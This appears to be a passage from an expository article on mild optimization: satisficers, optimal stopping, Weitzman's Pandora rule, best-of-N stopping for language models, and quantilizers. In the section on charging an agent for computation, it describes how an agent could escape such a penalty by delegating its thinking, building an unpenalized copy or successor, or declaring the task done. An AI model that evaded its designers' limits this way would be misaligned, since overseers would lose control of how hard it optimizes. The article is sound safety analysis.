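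Comparing expected utilities shows that if staying a satisficer meets the threshold, becoming a maximizer does too, so self-replacement is nearly always an acceptable plan. The further claim that self-replacement is less work is about search order. Armstrong didn't prove that claim, and whether it is true depends on how hard the task is and how easily the agent can rewrite itself.

Several readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the threshold, while staying the same might not. Another reader gave an example where staying the same falls short. Sally, a satisficer who wants at least nine paperclips in expectation, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows that if she wins she will take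 the nine, because nine is good enough. Her expected total is 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine, for an expected total of 9. So the only way to meet her target is to become a maximizer before the toss.

Sally's problem comes from judging one move at a time, and it arises only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she could decide to refuse the nine without rewriting herself. A maximizer would choose the same strategy here. But as another commenter noted, when several strategies are above the threshold, a satisficer that commits in advance can still use its original rule to choose among them.

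Yudkowsky, in Arbital, calls an agent reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of making decisions, and reflectively stable if it also rejects the alternatives and so stays as it is. He thinks satisficers are consistent but not stable, because a satisficer would approve of building another satisficer but may equally approve of building a maximizer. Many steps in planning involve choosing one of several good candidates, and taking the highest-ranked is often as easy as taking one at random. If an agent takes the highest-ranked often enough, it can lose its mildness without rewriting itself or making any single dramatic decision.

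In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong went further and said that satisficers aren't even consistent, since in some situations they would rather be maximizers. The two claims can both be true because Yudkowsky's satisficer applies its threshold to whole policies, while Sally applies hers to each move.

Armstrong's main purpose in that post was to describe an agent that doesn't turn into a maximizer. Its expected utility has to lie between two bounds, much like the aspirations in the previous section. It generally won't become a plain maximizer, because that might take it over the upper bound. A companion post, *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), explains how this agent differs from a satisficer. A satisficer accepts any expected utility that meets its threshold, however high, so it accepts whatever a maximizer would choose. An agent with an upper bound rejects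 options whose expected utility is above that bound.

An agent that only wants its expected value to fall within a range can make circular choices. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected value between 4 and 6. One action will be removed at random, and the agent must decide in advance what to choose from each remaining pair. It can choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which gives an average of 5. No maximizer of expected utility would make these choices, because they are circular. Yet of the eight ways to fix one choice for each pair, only the two circular ones give an average within the range.

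Another of Armstrong's examples contains an arithmetic error. The agent sees two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and receives the one it picks. If both are above one half, it takes the higher, and otherwise it picks at random. Armstrong gives the expected value as 19/48, which is too low, since picking at random every time gives 24/48. The correct value is 1/4 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 25/48. His point still holds, because an agent aiming for an expected value of 25/48 could use this policy, which doesn't correspond to maximizing any natural utility function.

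Armstrong didn't think he had solved the problem, and he told a commenter that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. Like the agent with an exact target, this agent can still mix an extreme plan with a useless one. It may also avoid learning things. If its goal is to keep its confidence in some claim between 40% and 60%, it does better not to watch a video that would settle the matter.

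### Choosing from a list

Economists have also studied this question outside AI. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) replaces the usual assumption that people choose from a set with the assumption that they meet their options one after another. The list may be physical, like search results, or virtual, like the options a proposer produces or the journals that come to a researcher's mind when she wonders where to submit a paper.

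Rubinstein and Salant's central axiom is partition independence. If a person cuts a list into two parts, chooses from each part, and then chooses between the two winners in their original order, the result should be the same as choosing from the whole list. They proved that this is equivalent to requiring that removing an unchosen option never changes the choice.

Taking the first acceptable option satisfies the axiom. If the first part contains an acceptable option, its first one wins there and then beats whatever comes out of the second part. If it doesn't, the first acceptable option in the second part wins. (If nothing is acceptable, the chooser takes the last option on the list.)

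They then proved that every rule satisfying the axiom has the same form. The person ranks the options, allowing ties, and picks the highest-ranked option on the list. If a group of options ties for the top, she takes the first or the last of them, depending on the group. A satisficer has only two groups. She takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option on the list if none is satisfactory. She is therefore a maximizer with a very coarse ranking who uses the order of the list to break ties. When fifty plans are satisfactory, the order alone determines which of them she picks.

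If the search order is random and doesn't depend on which options are available, removing one option never lowers the chance that any other is chosen. Suppose a designer bans a harmful plan that a system keeps returning. If the proposer puts plans that give the agent more control first, the search will then return whichever remaining acceptable plan gives it the most control. With 50 acceptable plans, the first ban reduces the hidden optimization only from log2 50 to log2 49, a drop of about 0.03 bits.

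Comparing plans in pairs is not a safe way to find out what a search will return. Suppose a proposer offers plans in the order a, b, c half the time and c, b, a the other half, and all three are acceptable. In tests of two plans at a time, each plan wins half the time, so the proposer looks unbiased. But when all three are available, the search never returns b, because a or c always comes first. This can happen when the proposer has a few habitual orders, but not with independent draws, where the odds between two acceptable plans stay the same whatever else is available.

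Rubinstein and Salant showed that if one records every option a person chooses under at least one order, her choices look like those of an ordinary maximizer who is indifferent among the best options. An observer who has only this record can't tell which options the order favours.

*Decisions over Sequences* (Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, 2022) extended the model to endless sequences, where the chooser also has to decide when to stop. Its satisficer takes the first acceptable option among the first k, or the best of those k if none is acceptable. If every option is acceptable, it takes the first one, so the order alone decides the outcome. If only the best option is acceptable, it picks the best of the first k, and the order matters only because it determines which options those are.

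They also proved, more generally, that if the number of distinct options is finite, any sequence of them can occur, and the chooser always stops eventually, then there is a fixed limit on how many steps the chooser can take. Without such a limit, there would be infinitely many sequences on which the chooser takes longer and longer to stop. Infinitely many of them would share the same first option, infinitely many of those would share the same second option, and so on. Following these shared options would give a sequence on which the chooser never stops, which contradicts the assumption. So a search that is guaranteed to finish under these conditions can never return a plan that appears only after the limit, however good the plan is.

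Whoever arranges the list has some power over the result. *The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016), which models shoppers choosing from a shelf, notes that moving a product towards the start of the list makes a satisficing buyer, who takes the first good-enough product, more likely to choose it, but doesn't affect a buyer who compares everything.

People often follow a list's order even when that order is arbitrary. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal, with time to read only three of seven recommended papers, numbered arbitrarily. Of the students, 79% chose to read paper 1 and only 14% chose paper 5. About 40% picked papers 1, 2 and 3. The survey was short and hypothetical, and it measured which papers students would read rather than which they would publish, but a paper that nobody reads can't be chosen for publication.

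### When the order makes no difference

The construction with v works for any quantity, including ones nobody cares about. For example, a search might return the acceptable plan whose file name comes last in the alphabet. That would be a full 5.6 bits of hidden optimization, but it would do no harm.

To see when the order matters, let w(x) be the real value of plan x, including everything the score leaves out. Let n be the number of acceptable plans and P(x) the chance that the search returns x. Compared with choosing evenly among the acceptable plans, the order changes the expected value by

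the sum, over every x in A, of (P(x) − 1/n) × w(x).

The search order does not change the expected value of the chosen plan if all the acceptable plans are equally valuable, because the differences in probability add up to zero. The change is also zero if the plans that come up more often are, on average, as good as the others. It can never be larger than the gap in value between the best and worst acceptable plans. In the earlier example with five harmful plans among 50, the order accounts for the whole rise in the chance of harm, from 10% to 53%. If the five plans had differed from the rest only in colour, the same order would not have made the expected outcome any worse.

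Most real tasks fall somewhere between the search for a proof and the search for a grid controller. Making the test stricter about things people care about narrows the gap between the best and worst plans that pass, so the search order has less effect on the outcome.

Which plan a search reaches first depends on the task. In Armstrong's example, a breadth-first search for a way to make one paperclip would find "press the button" almost immediately and stop there. The cream cheese plan also meets the threshold, but it takes many more steps. The example shows that the threshold doesn't rule out bad plans, but it gives no reason to think that a real search would reach one first.

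His 2011 argument is more worrying because it concerns tasks for which the ordinary plan is complicated and the dangerous one may be short. Whether there are many such tasks is an empirical question, and he doesn't try to answer it with data in his posts. The answer also depends on the proposer. By the same proof, a search that proposes the most easily reversed plans first will return the most reversible plan that passes.

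## The case for deriving order and stopping point from search costs

In the examples so far, somebody picked the threshold, and the searcher considered plans in whatever order the proposer produced them. Optimal stopping theory, the mathematics of when to stop looking and act, can be used to calculate both. The searcher estimates the cost of each look and what it is likely to turn up, then finds the threshold and order that give the best average result after subtracting search costs. On this view, satisficing is maximizing with search costs taken into account.

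### The secretary problem

In the best-known stopping problem, an employer interviews a known number of applicants for one job, in random order. She can rank each applicant against the ones she has already met, but she has no other measure of how good they are. She has to hire or reject each one on the spot and can't call anyone back. She wins only if she hires the best one.

With a large number of applicants, her best strategy is to reject about the first 37% and then hire the first applicant who is better than everyone before. To see where the 37% comes from, suppose she rejects the first fraction s of the applicants, and the best applicant arrives later, at a fraction t of the way through. She hires him only if the best of the people before him was in that first fraction, which has probability s/t. Otherwise she has already hired someone else. Integrating s/t over t from s to 1 gives her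 total chance of hiring the best applicant, −s ln s, which is highest at s = 1/e, or about 0.37.

Her chance of hiring the best applicant is then also about 37%. Another 37% of the time, the best applicant was in the group she rejected, so nobody later can beat him and she is left with the last person in line. In the remaining 26% of cases, she hires someone who beats the early group but isn't the best.

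The employer in the secretary problem hires the first applicant to clear a bar, but she isn't following a first-acceptable rule. A satisficer knows what she would settle for before she starts, and hires the first applicant if he is good enough. The employer rejects the first applicant even if he is brilliant, because she has no way to tell. She uses the first 37% of applicants to find out where the bar should be, and she needs a high one because second best is worth nothing to her.

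Searches for plans usually differ from this because the searcher can score each plan, can go back to an earlier one, and must spend time, money or effort examining each one. Under these conditions, the optimal rule is a satisficer's rule, which accepts the first plan that is good enough.

### A threshold from the cost of looking

Suppose each draw costs c, in the same units as the score, and the best plan found so far scores y. Another draw helps only if its score X is higher than y, so the average gain from it is E[max(X − y, 0)]. This gain shrinks as y rises. The reservation value r is the score at which the gain equals the cost:

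E[max(X − r, 0)] = c.

If the best plan so far scores below r, another draw is worth its price. Once a plan scores r or more, it isn't. Since the best score in hand never goes down, a draw that isn't worth paying for now won't be worth paying for later, so the searcher only has to think one draw ahead. The optimal rule is to accept the first plan that scores at least r. (This assumes that the draws are independent and that the searcher knows the distribution of scores.)

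If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gain at r is (1 − r)²/2, so

r = 1 − √(2c).

A draw passes with probability 1 − r, so the search takes 1/(1 − r) draws on average. The table also gives the optimization in bits, using Yudkowsky's measure from the previous section.

| Cost per draw | Threshold | Average draws | Average score accepted | Average search bill | Bits from the threshold |
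|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.6 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 9.0 |

In every row, the average score minus the total search cost equals the threshold. So the reservation value is also the expected net value of the whole search.

The same rule produces different behaviour in each row. At a cost of 0.02 the searcher accepts anything in the top fifth, while at 0.000002 it holds out for the top 0.2%. Every hundredfold fall in the cost multiplies the number of draws by ten, so the satisficer gradually becomes a near-maximizer. If the cost is above 0.5, even one draw isn't worthwhile.

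With other distributions, the number of draws can rise faster as the cost falls. If scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the threshold is ln(1/c). At a cost of 0.02, the threshold is 3.9 and the search takes 50 draws on average. At 0.0002, it is 8.5 and the search takes 5,000. A hundredfold fall in cost means a hundred times as many draws, because there is no highest possible score.

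### Which option to look at first

When every draw comes from the same distribution, the searcher has no reason to prefer one order to another. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the problem for options that differ. In his problem, Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward whose probability distribution she knows, and each has its own opening cost. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best reward she has found.

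Weitzman gave each box its own reservation value, calculated as above from that box's cost and distribution. Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and stop when the best reward in hand is higher than the reservation value of every closed box. He proved that no other strategy does better on average.

For example, option A pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, and costs 1 to inspect. Option B always pays 6 and costs 0.5 to inspect. A's reservation value r solves 0.5 × (10 − r) = 1, which gives 8, and B's solves 6 − r = 0.5, which gives 5.5. The searcher should therefore inspect A first, even though B pays more on average.

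| Order | If A pays 10 | If A pays nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 | 6.75 |
| B first | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 | 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 | 6.50 |

Both rows assume that she stops optimally. If she opens B first and finds 6, it is still worth paying 1 for an even chance of 4 more, so she always opens both. If she opens A first, she can stop half the time. She ends up with the same option either way, and opening A first only saves her 0.5 half the time.

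The order matters more for a satisficer with a fixed threshold of 6. If she looks at A first, she does what Weitzman recommends and averages 6.75. If she looks at B first, she accepts it and stops, with 5.5. A bad order lowers her average by 1.25 instead of 0.25, because her threshold doesn't depend on what is still in the other box.

In Weitzman's own example, a company is considering two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop and would save 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and would save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Omega also takes twice as long, at an interest rate of 10% per period. The company should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and is worth 55.5 on its own, compared with 19.7 for omega. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because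 the company doesn't need alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop it if omega fails.

Other things being equal, then, the efficient order tries the riskier option first. A box's reservation value depends only on how often the box pays more than that value, and by how much. If option A paid −1,000 instead of nothing when it failed, its reservation value would still be 8, because Pandora would open the box and not take what was inside.

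That is fine when looking is harmless, as when a planner tests a schedule in a simulation. It isn't fine when the only way to find out what a plan does is to carry it out. Weitzman mentions this possibility in a footnote, where opening a box may cause a catastrophic accident that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. If the chance of an accident is a, the reservation value solves

(1 − a) × E[max(X − r, 0)] − a × r = c.

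If inspecting A carries a 10% chance of an accident, its reservation value falls from 8 to about 6.4, and Pandora should still open it first. She should open B first only if the chance is above about 16%. In the model, an accident means only that Pandora loses the reward. If an accident could also hurt other people, the designer would have to add that harm to the cost of inspection.

### Plans that either pass or fail

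In many searches, any solution that works will do. In 1955 Simon had no theory of the order in which people examine alternatives. Twenty years later, he and Joseph Kadane worked out which order minimizes the expected cost of the search when every solution is equally good. In their example, a searcher looks for buried treasure at several sites, each with its own chance of containing a chest and its own cost of digging. The searcher should dig in descending order of the chance of success per unit of cost.

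Suppose site 1 succeeds with probability p₁ at cost c₁, and site 2 with probability p₂ at cost c₂. Digging at site 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ on average, because the searcher pays for site 2 only if site 1 fails. Digging at site 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁ on average. The first total is smaller exactly when p₁/c₁ is larger than p₂/c₂. In a longer list, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order lowers the average cost, so the best list is in descending order of p/c.

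Weitzman's rule gives the same answer. If success is worth R, a site's reservation value is R − c/p, which is highest where p/c is highest. An earlier paper, *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (1969), covers the case where an object is in one of several boxes and a search of the right box may miss it. If the reward is the same wherever the object is, it is best either to search the box with the highest chance of finding it per unit of cost or to stop.

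The calculation gets hard when some steps must come before others, as when a digger has to clear the upper layer of a site before reaching the lower one. Orponen and Greiner (1990) note that finding the best order is NP-hard for the general version Simon and Kadane studied, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A real system would usually have to use a good guess.

As the previous section described, searching in any fixed order returns the acceptable plan with the highest value of some quantity v. In the efficient order, v is the chance of passing divided by the effort of checking, so the search has the side effect of selecting for plans that look likely to pass and are easy to check.

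Suppose a company can draw up a delivery schedule in two ways. Schedules that rely on overtime take one minute to check and pass 30% of the time. Schedules that spread the work evenly take ten minutes to check and pass 60% of the time. If the company checks one of each and stops when one passes, the search takes 8 minutes on average starting with the overtime schedule and 10.4 starting with the even one. The company finds an acceptable schedule 72% of the time in either order. But 42% of accepted schedules rely on overtime when the company checks the overtime schedule first, compared with 17% when it checks the even one first. If the checks don't cover the drivers' wellbeing, the calculation includes the 2.4 minutes saved but not the additional overtime.

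### Charging an agent for its own thinking

If higher search costs lead to lower thresholds, a designer could make an AI system milder by raising its search costs. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) develops this idea. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip. Its utility function can therefore penalize its own computation, which gives it a reason to think less.

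The post uses a slot machine that prints tickets worth random amounts from 0 to 1. Each ticket costs c, and the player can buy as many as she likes but cash in only one. This is the uniform case in the table above, so she should stop once she has a ticket worth at least 1 − √(2c). An agent that gives up a fixed amount of value for each strategy it evaluates should likewise satisfice over strategies.

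Armstrong and Yudkowsky worried that an ordinary satisficer may have no objection to turning itself into a maximizer. This approach may avoid that problem because the agent is already a maximizer. It stops early because doing so gives the highest expected utility once the computation is taken into account, so at least in this simple model it has no reason to replace its decision procedure.

A designer can also penalize an agent for the time it takes. Suppose the agent's score U(T) runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the state of the world at a moment T, which the agent chooses. The agent maximizes U(T) − λT, where λ is the penalty per hour. If λ is 0.01, the penalty for working more than 100 hours exceeds any possible gain in U. Time is easier to specify than low impact because it is a single quantity that can be measured without a theory of what people value.

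How mildly the agent optimizes depends on how much it can do in an hour. Suppose U(T) = 1 − e^(−T/10), with T in hours, so the score rises quickly at first and then levels off. At λ = 0.01 the agent stops after 23 hours with a score of 0.90. Under the same penalty, an agent that works ten times as fast stops after 4.6 hours, but by then it has done 46 hours of the slower agent's work and its score is 0.99.

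The charge on computation loses its effect as computation gets cheaper, unless the designer keeps raising it. But a charge high enough to restrain a powerful agent may also stop it doing anything useful, since both planning and doing the task take computation. According to the 2022 post, planning and doing are hard to separate in practice, so a general penalty on computation would also favour plans that are simple to carry out, whether or not they are better. Sometimes the agent's best option would be to switch itself off, because the task is nearly done or too hard to be worth the computation.

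The agent could also avoid the penalty by handing the thinking to another system whose computation doesn't count, or by building a copy of itself without the penalty. If the penalty is on time, it might build a successor and then declare the task over. The post argues that a penalty that works even a little offers some protection against this, because an agent that isn't searching very hard may take an ordinary good-enough action before it finds a way around the penalty.

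That protection wears off over many steps. If the agent has a 1% chance of escaping the penalty at each step, the chance that it has escaped is 63% after 100 steps and over 99% after 500. Once it escapes, it searches harder, and a partial escape makes a full one more likely, so the change from mild to extreme behaviour could be sudden. According to the post, a straightforward version is unlikely to produce stable mildness, though the general direction is weakly to moderately promising.

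### Deciding when to stop sampling a language model

Optimal stopping is already used in AI, though to save money rather than to limit optimization. In best-of-N sampling, a common way to get better answers from a language model, the model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The reward model is a second model trained to score answers, often by predicting which ones people would prefer. This method wastes computation when one of the first few answers is already excellent.

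Stopping at the first good-enough answer can cut the number of samples roughly in half, provided that the system draws answers one at a time and knows the distribution of scores. To calculate this, we can replace each score with its rank among all the answers the model might give to that question, so that the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best of N answers then has an average rank of N/(N + 1). A search that takes the first answer above a fixed threshold, and needs M draws on average, reaches an average rank of 1 − 1/(2M). The two are equal when M = (N + 1)/2. To match the best of 40 answers, the threshold search therefore needs 20.5 draws on average, which is 48.75% fewer.

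Real systems don't know the score distribution. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) treated each answer as a box and had the system learn the threshold while sampling. After a minimum number of answers, their algorithm estimates the upper end of the score distribution and calculates a reservation value, set slightly high as a precaution. It stops when the best score so far exceeds that value.

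The experiments covered 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, for 1,600 combinations. For each combination, 960 answers were scored in advance and replayed in 100 random orders. At equal average numbers of samples, the adaptive method beat best-of-N more than 54% of the time for most cost settings (50% would mean no advantage). In another test, the user set a target quality directly, as a satisficer would, instead of deriving it from a cost. For fairly demanding targets, this version used 15% to 35% fewer samples than best-of-N at the same quality.

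Drawing answers one at a time is slow, however, and users don't like waiting. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier's *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) allows at most two batches. The system uses the best score in the first batch and the time that batch took to determine whether to draw a second one and how large to make it. If the first batch was slow, the threshold is lower, because a second batch would probably be slow too.

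With no penalty for waiting, the method matched best-of-40 quality with 10.1% fewer samples. A version that knew the true score distribution saved 25.0%, so having to estimate the distribution lost more than half of the possible saving. When the penalty for waiting was high and larger batches took proportionally longer, the method cut the combined penalty for samples and waiting by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured delay. When the penalty was high but the server could write all the answers as fast as one, the saving was about zero, and the system may as well request all the answers at once and take the best. These results come from simulations with an assumed model of delays, and Jacobson and colleagues haven't tested the method on a live server.

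Weitzman's rule also fails when the searcher opens boxes in batches. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) adds a fixed setup cost for each batch, so the cost of opening a box depends on which other boxes are opened with it.

Weitzman's full rule, which sets both the search order and the stopping point, is useful when a company has several AI models to choose from. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) treats each model as a box. A router starts with a rough estimate of how well each model would answer a question, and can spend more compute on a better one, for example by reading the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of the model's reasoning. It refines these estimates in order of reservation value. Because the router can also choose a model without getting the better estimate, the best strategy is NP-hard to find, so the router uses an approximation.

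They measured the loss from choosing the wrong model plus the cost of the estimates, averaged over a range of prices. Lower is better.

| Method | Mathematics | Factual questions with retrieval | Over 100 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay for the better estimate | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Always pay for every model | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Pay for the models closest to the favourite | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
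| Pay in order of reservation value | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

The simple rule in the third row uses the budget set by the Weitzman-style router, so the last two rows differ only in which estimates the system obtains. The better order gives no advantage in mathematics and a small one elsewhere. But when a system spent the same budget on estimates picked at random, it scored 0.175, 0.162 and 0.438, which is worse in all three tests than obtaining no estimates. The gain therefore depends on which estimates the system obtains, even though the simple rule picks them almost as well as the reservation values do. When the search cost was low, the router obtained nearly all the estimates, as the theory predicts.

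Other work applies the same idea to different decisions. In *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026), a service sends each request to one model after another until an answer is good enough, and learns the reservation values from experience. *Re-FORC* (2025) decides which half-finished line of reasoning to continue using the Gittins index, which is related to the reservation value but applies to options that open in stages. The survey *The Gittins Index* (2025) introduces the index through Pandora's box as the easiest case to understand. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) stops sampling once it is clear enough which answer the model gives most often.

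The savings can be much larger when the aim is to measure something rather than to find a high score. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method for testing language models that stops repeating a question once the estimate of the model's performance on it is precise enough. In a test with 200 questions and up to 10 repetitions of each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials across nine settings, and the overall conclusions were equivalent to those of the full run.

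Weitzman's searcher keeps the best reward she has found, so she loses nothing by looking further except the search cost. But *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that reasoning models sometimes abandon a correct answer after thinking for longer, so the best amount of thinking is limited even when computation is free. With a moderate charge for computation, stopping after about 6,000 tokens used roughly half the computation and lost about 6% in accuracy.

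### When the calculation goes wrong

All of these calculations assume that looking at an option reveals what it is really worth. If the score is a flawed proxy, the calculated threshold can be the wrong one, and the error grows as search gets cheaper. Suppose 1,000 plans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the plan with the highest score got there by exploiting a mistake in the scoring. A searcher draws plans at random and uses the thresholds from the first table:

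| Cost per draw | Plans that pass | Chance of accepting the flawed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.0002 | 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.000002 | 2 | 1 in 2 |

The searcher follows the optimal rule in every row, and only the search cost per draw changes. A designer who knew how real value declines at very high scores could calculate the reservation value from real value instead of from the score, but then she would already have a better score to use.

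Kalayci and colleagues, like Jacobson and colleagues, measured quality with the reward model that chose the answers. Their results therefore show that a system can reach the same score with fewer samples, but not whether people would find the answers as good. Fisch and colleagues compared models by the reward their answers actually earned, minus a charge for the more expensive model. In the mathematics test, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct.

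The distribution of scores may also be unknown. Two sources of answers may look the same for the first hundred draws, even though one of them has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of producing something enormously better. A searcher who stops after a hundred draws will usually miss it, and one who carries on will waste many draws if the source is the ordinary one. Kalayci and colleagues note that no stopping rule can have a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution, so theirs applies only when the distribution belongs to a known family. Estimates from small samples also tend to be biased. Jacobson and colleagues found that a simple estimate made the best answer in the first batch look closer to the top than it was, which would make the search stop too early.

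Weitzman acknowledged the limits of his rule. It fails if the boxes are related, because it may then be worth opening one mainly to learn about the others. Related boxes are common in practice, since a model that revises its own drafts produces plans that resemble one another. The rule can also fail if the searcher may open only some of the boxes. A company that can develop only one technology should choose alpha, even though omega comes first when it can try both. A searcher who dislikes risk should lean towards safer boxes than the rule recommends. Weitzman still thought that something like his rule should be part of any good search strategy.

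Weitzman also noted that when two boxes have the same reservation value, Pandora's expected reward minus search costs is the same whichever she opens first. The order may still affect things the reward leaves out, but the calculation gives no reason to choose one order over another for their sake.

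## The case for randomizing the search order

Weitzman's rule doesn't specify how to break ties, and a satisficer treats all acceptable plans as tied. If nobody knows of a search order worth trusting, one option is to choose the order by a fair lottery, which gives no plan an advantage for needing few resources, being familiar or giving the system control over people.

### Shuffling the list

If every search order is equally likely and k plans are acceptable, a search that stops at the first acceptable plan returns each of them with probability 1/k. For any two acceptable plans x and y, swapping their positions turns each order in which x is the first acceptable plan into one in which y is, and vice versa. So x and y are equally likely to be returned, and since this holds for every pair, all k plans are equally likely.

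The average length of the search follows from a similar argument. The k acceptable plans divide the shuffled list into k + 1 stretches, and an unacceptable plan is equally likely to land in any of them. It therefore comes before the first acceptable plan with probability 1/(k + 1). There are N − k unacceptable plans, so the search rejects (N − k)/(k + 1) of them on average and then accepts one. The total is

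(N + 1)/(k + 1).

With 50 acceptable plans among 1,000, that is 1,001/51, or about 19.6 inspections, slightly fewer than the 20 that independent draws take.

A shuffled search can still return the plan that gives the system the most control, but only by luck. For any quantity chosen before the shuffle, the chance of b or more bits of hidden optimization is at most 2^(−b), or about 3% for five bits.

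Shuffling the search order is also the safest choice for a designer who has no idea which plans are harmful. Suppose an opponent knows how often a search returns each of the 50 acceptable plans and then decides which five are harmful. He will choose the five returned most often. Those five have a combined probability of at least 10% in any search, and exactly 10% after a fair shuffle. A designer who knows something about which plans are harmful can get the risk below 10%, but a shuffle doesn't use that knowledge.

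Randomizing also loses time that a good order would save. If the company in the previous section's delivery example tossed a coin to decide which schedule to check first, its average search would take 9.2 minutes instead of 8, and 29% of its accepted schedules would rely on overtime instead of 42%.

### Quantilizers

Most searches have no list to shuffle, because nobody can write down every possible email or every way to run a power grid. Even if they could, an email picked uniformly at random from all possible strings of letters would be gibberish. A designer can instead draw plans from a base distribution she trusts, such as one that gives each action the probability that a person in the same position would take it. The post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust human behaviour. People may forget to mention some kinds of failure when they write down a goal, but they are unlikely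 to leave out the mistakes they often make.

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a design called a quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base distribution. If q is 0.01 and the base distribution is human behaviour, it picks from the best 1% of what a person might do.

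MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the design, calls it a formalization of satisficing. In one case the two are exactly the same:

1. A satisficer draws plans independently from the base distribution, which offers plan x with probability p(x).
2. The designer sets the threshold so that a single draw passes with probability q. The acceptable set A is then the top fraction q, and p(A) = q.
3. By the formula p(x)/p(A), the satisficer returns each acceptable plan with probability p(x)/q.
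4. The quantilizer picks from the same set with the same odds, so it also returns each plan with probability p(x)/q.

Ties complicate this a little. Suppose 0.5% of draws score 10, another 2% score 9, and q is 1%. A threshold of 10 accepts only 0.5% of draws, while a threshold of 9 accepts 2.5%. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses a definition in which the plans tied at the cut-off share the leftover probability in proportion to their base probability. A satisficer can do the same by accepting every plan that scores 10 and accepting a plan that scores 9 one time in four.

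Any satisficer that draws independently from a base distribution is a quantilizer for some q. If the designer fixes the score threshold, q depends on how rare passing scores are, and she may not find out that it is one in a billion. If she fixes q at 1% instead, the quantilizer samples from the top 1% even when none of it is very good. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes a threshold as given for its "quantilising agent" and leaves open when an agent could adjust that threshold itself.

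### How much a quantilizer can raise a risk

Suppose a plan drawn from the base distribution is dangerous with probability b. At worst, every dangerous plan passes, and the quantilizer returns one with probability b/q. If b is one in a million and q = 0.01, the quantilizer returns a dangerous plan at most one time in ten thousand.

The designer only has to know that dangerous plans are rare in the base distribution, not which plans they are. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely to be fine even if nobody can be sure of any particular one, whereas a maximizer may end up choosing only among dangerous plans.

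The table shows the trade for different values of q, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| q | Average number of draws | Average score accepted | Highest chance of a plan that the base distribution offers once in a million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.9999995 | No limit |

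Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds less to the score than the previous cut. *Embedded Agency* warns that adjusting a setting like this seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

The limit comes from the number of draws. A search can't return a dangerous plan without drawing one, and the chance that it draws one is at most b times the average number of draws. Best-of-100 sampling therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Lowering the cost per draw raises the limit because the searcher draws more plans. When that cost fell from 0.02 to 0.000002 in the previous section, she went from 5 draws to 500, and her highest possible risk rose a hundredfold.

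Taylor's own result covers harms of different sizes. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the harm that plan x does. The quantilizer's average harm is the sum of p(x)c(x)/q over the plans that pass, which is at most 1/q times the average harm of the base distribution. For q = 0.1 the factor is 10, and for q = 0.01 it is 100.

She also proved that no other rule with this guarantee does better. The designer doesn't know c, so the guarantee has to hold even if all the harm is in a single plan. The rule therefore can't return any plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution produces it. To get the highest expected utility within these limits, a designer gives the best plan as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer. Arbital describes a quantilizer as maximizing expected utility against an adversary who can make outcomes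 very bad if they would have been improbable without the agent.

### Successors and repeated decisions

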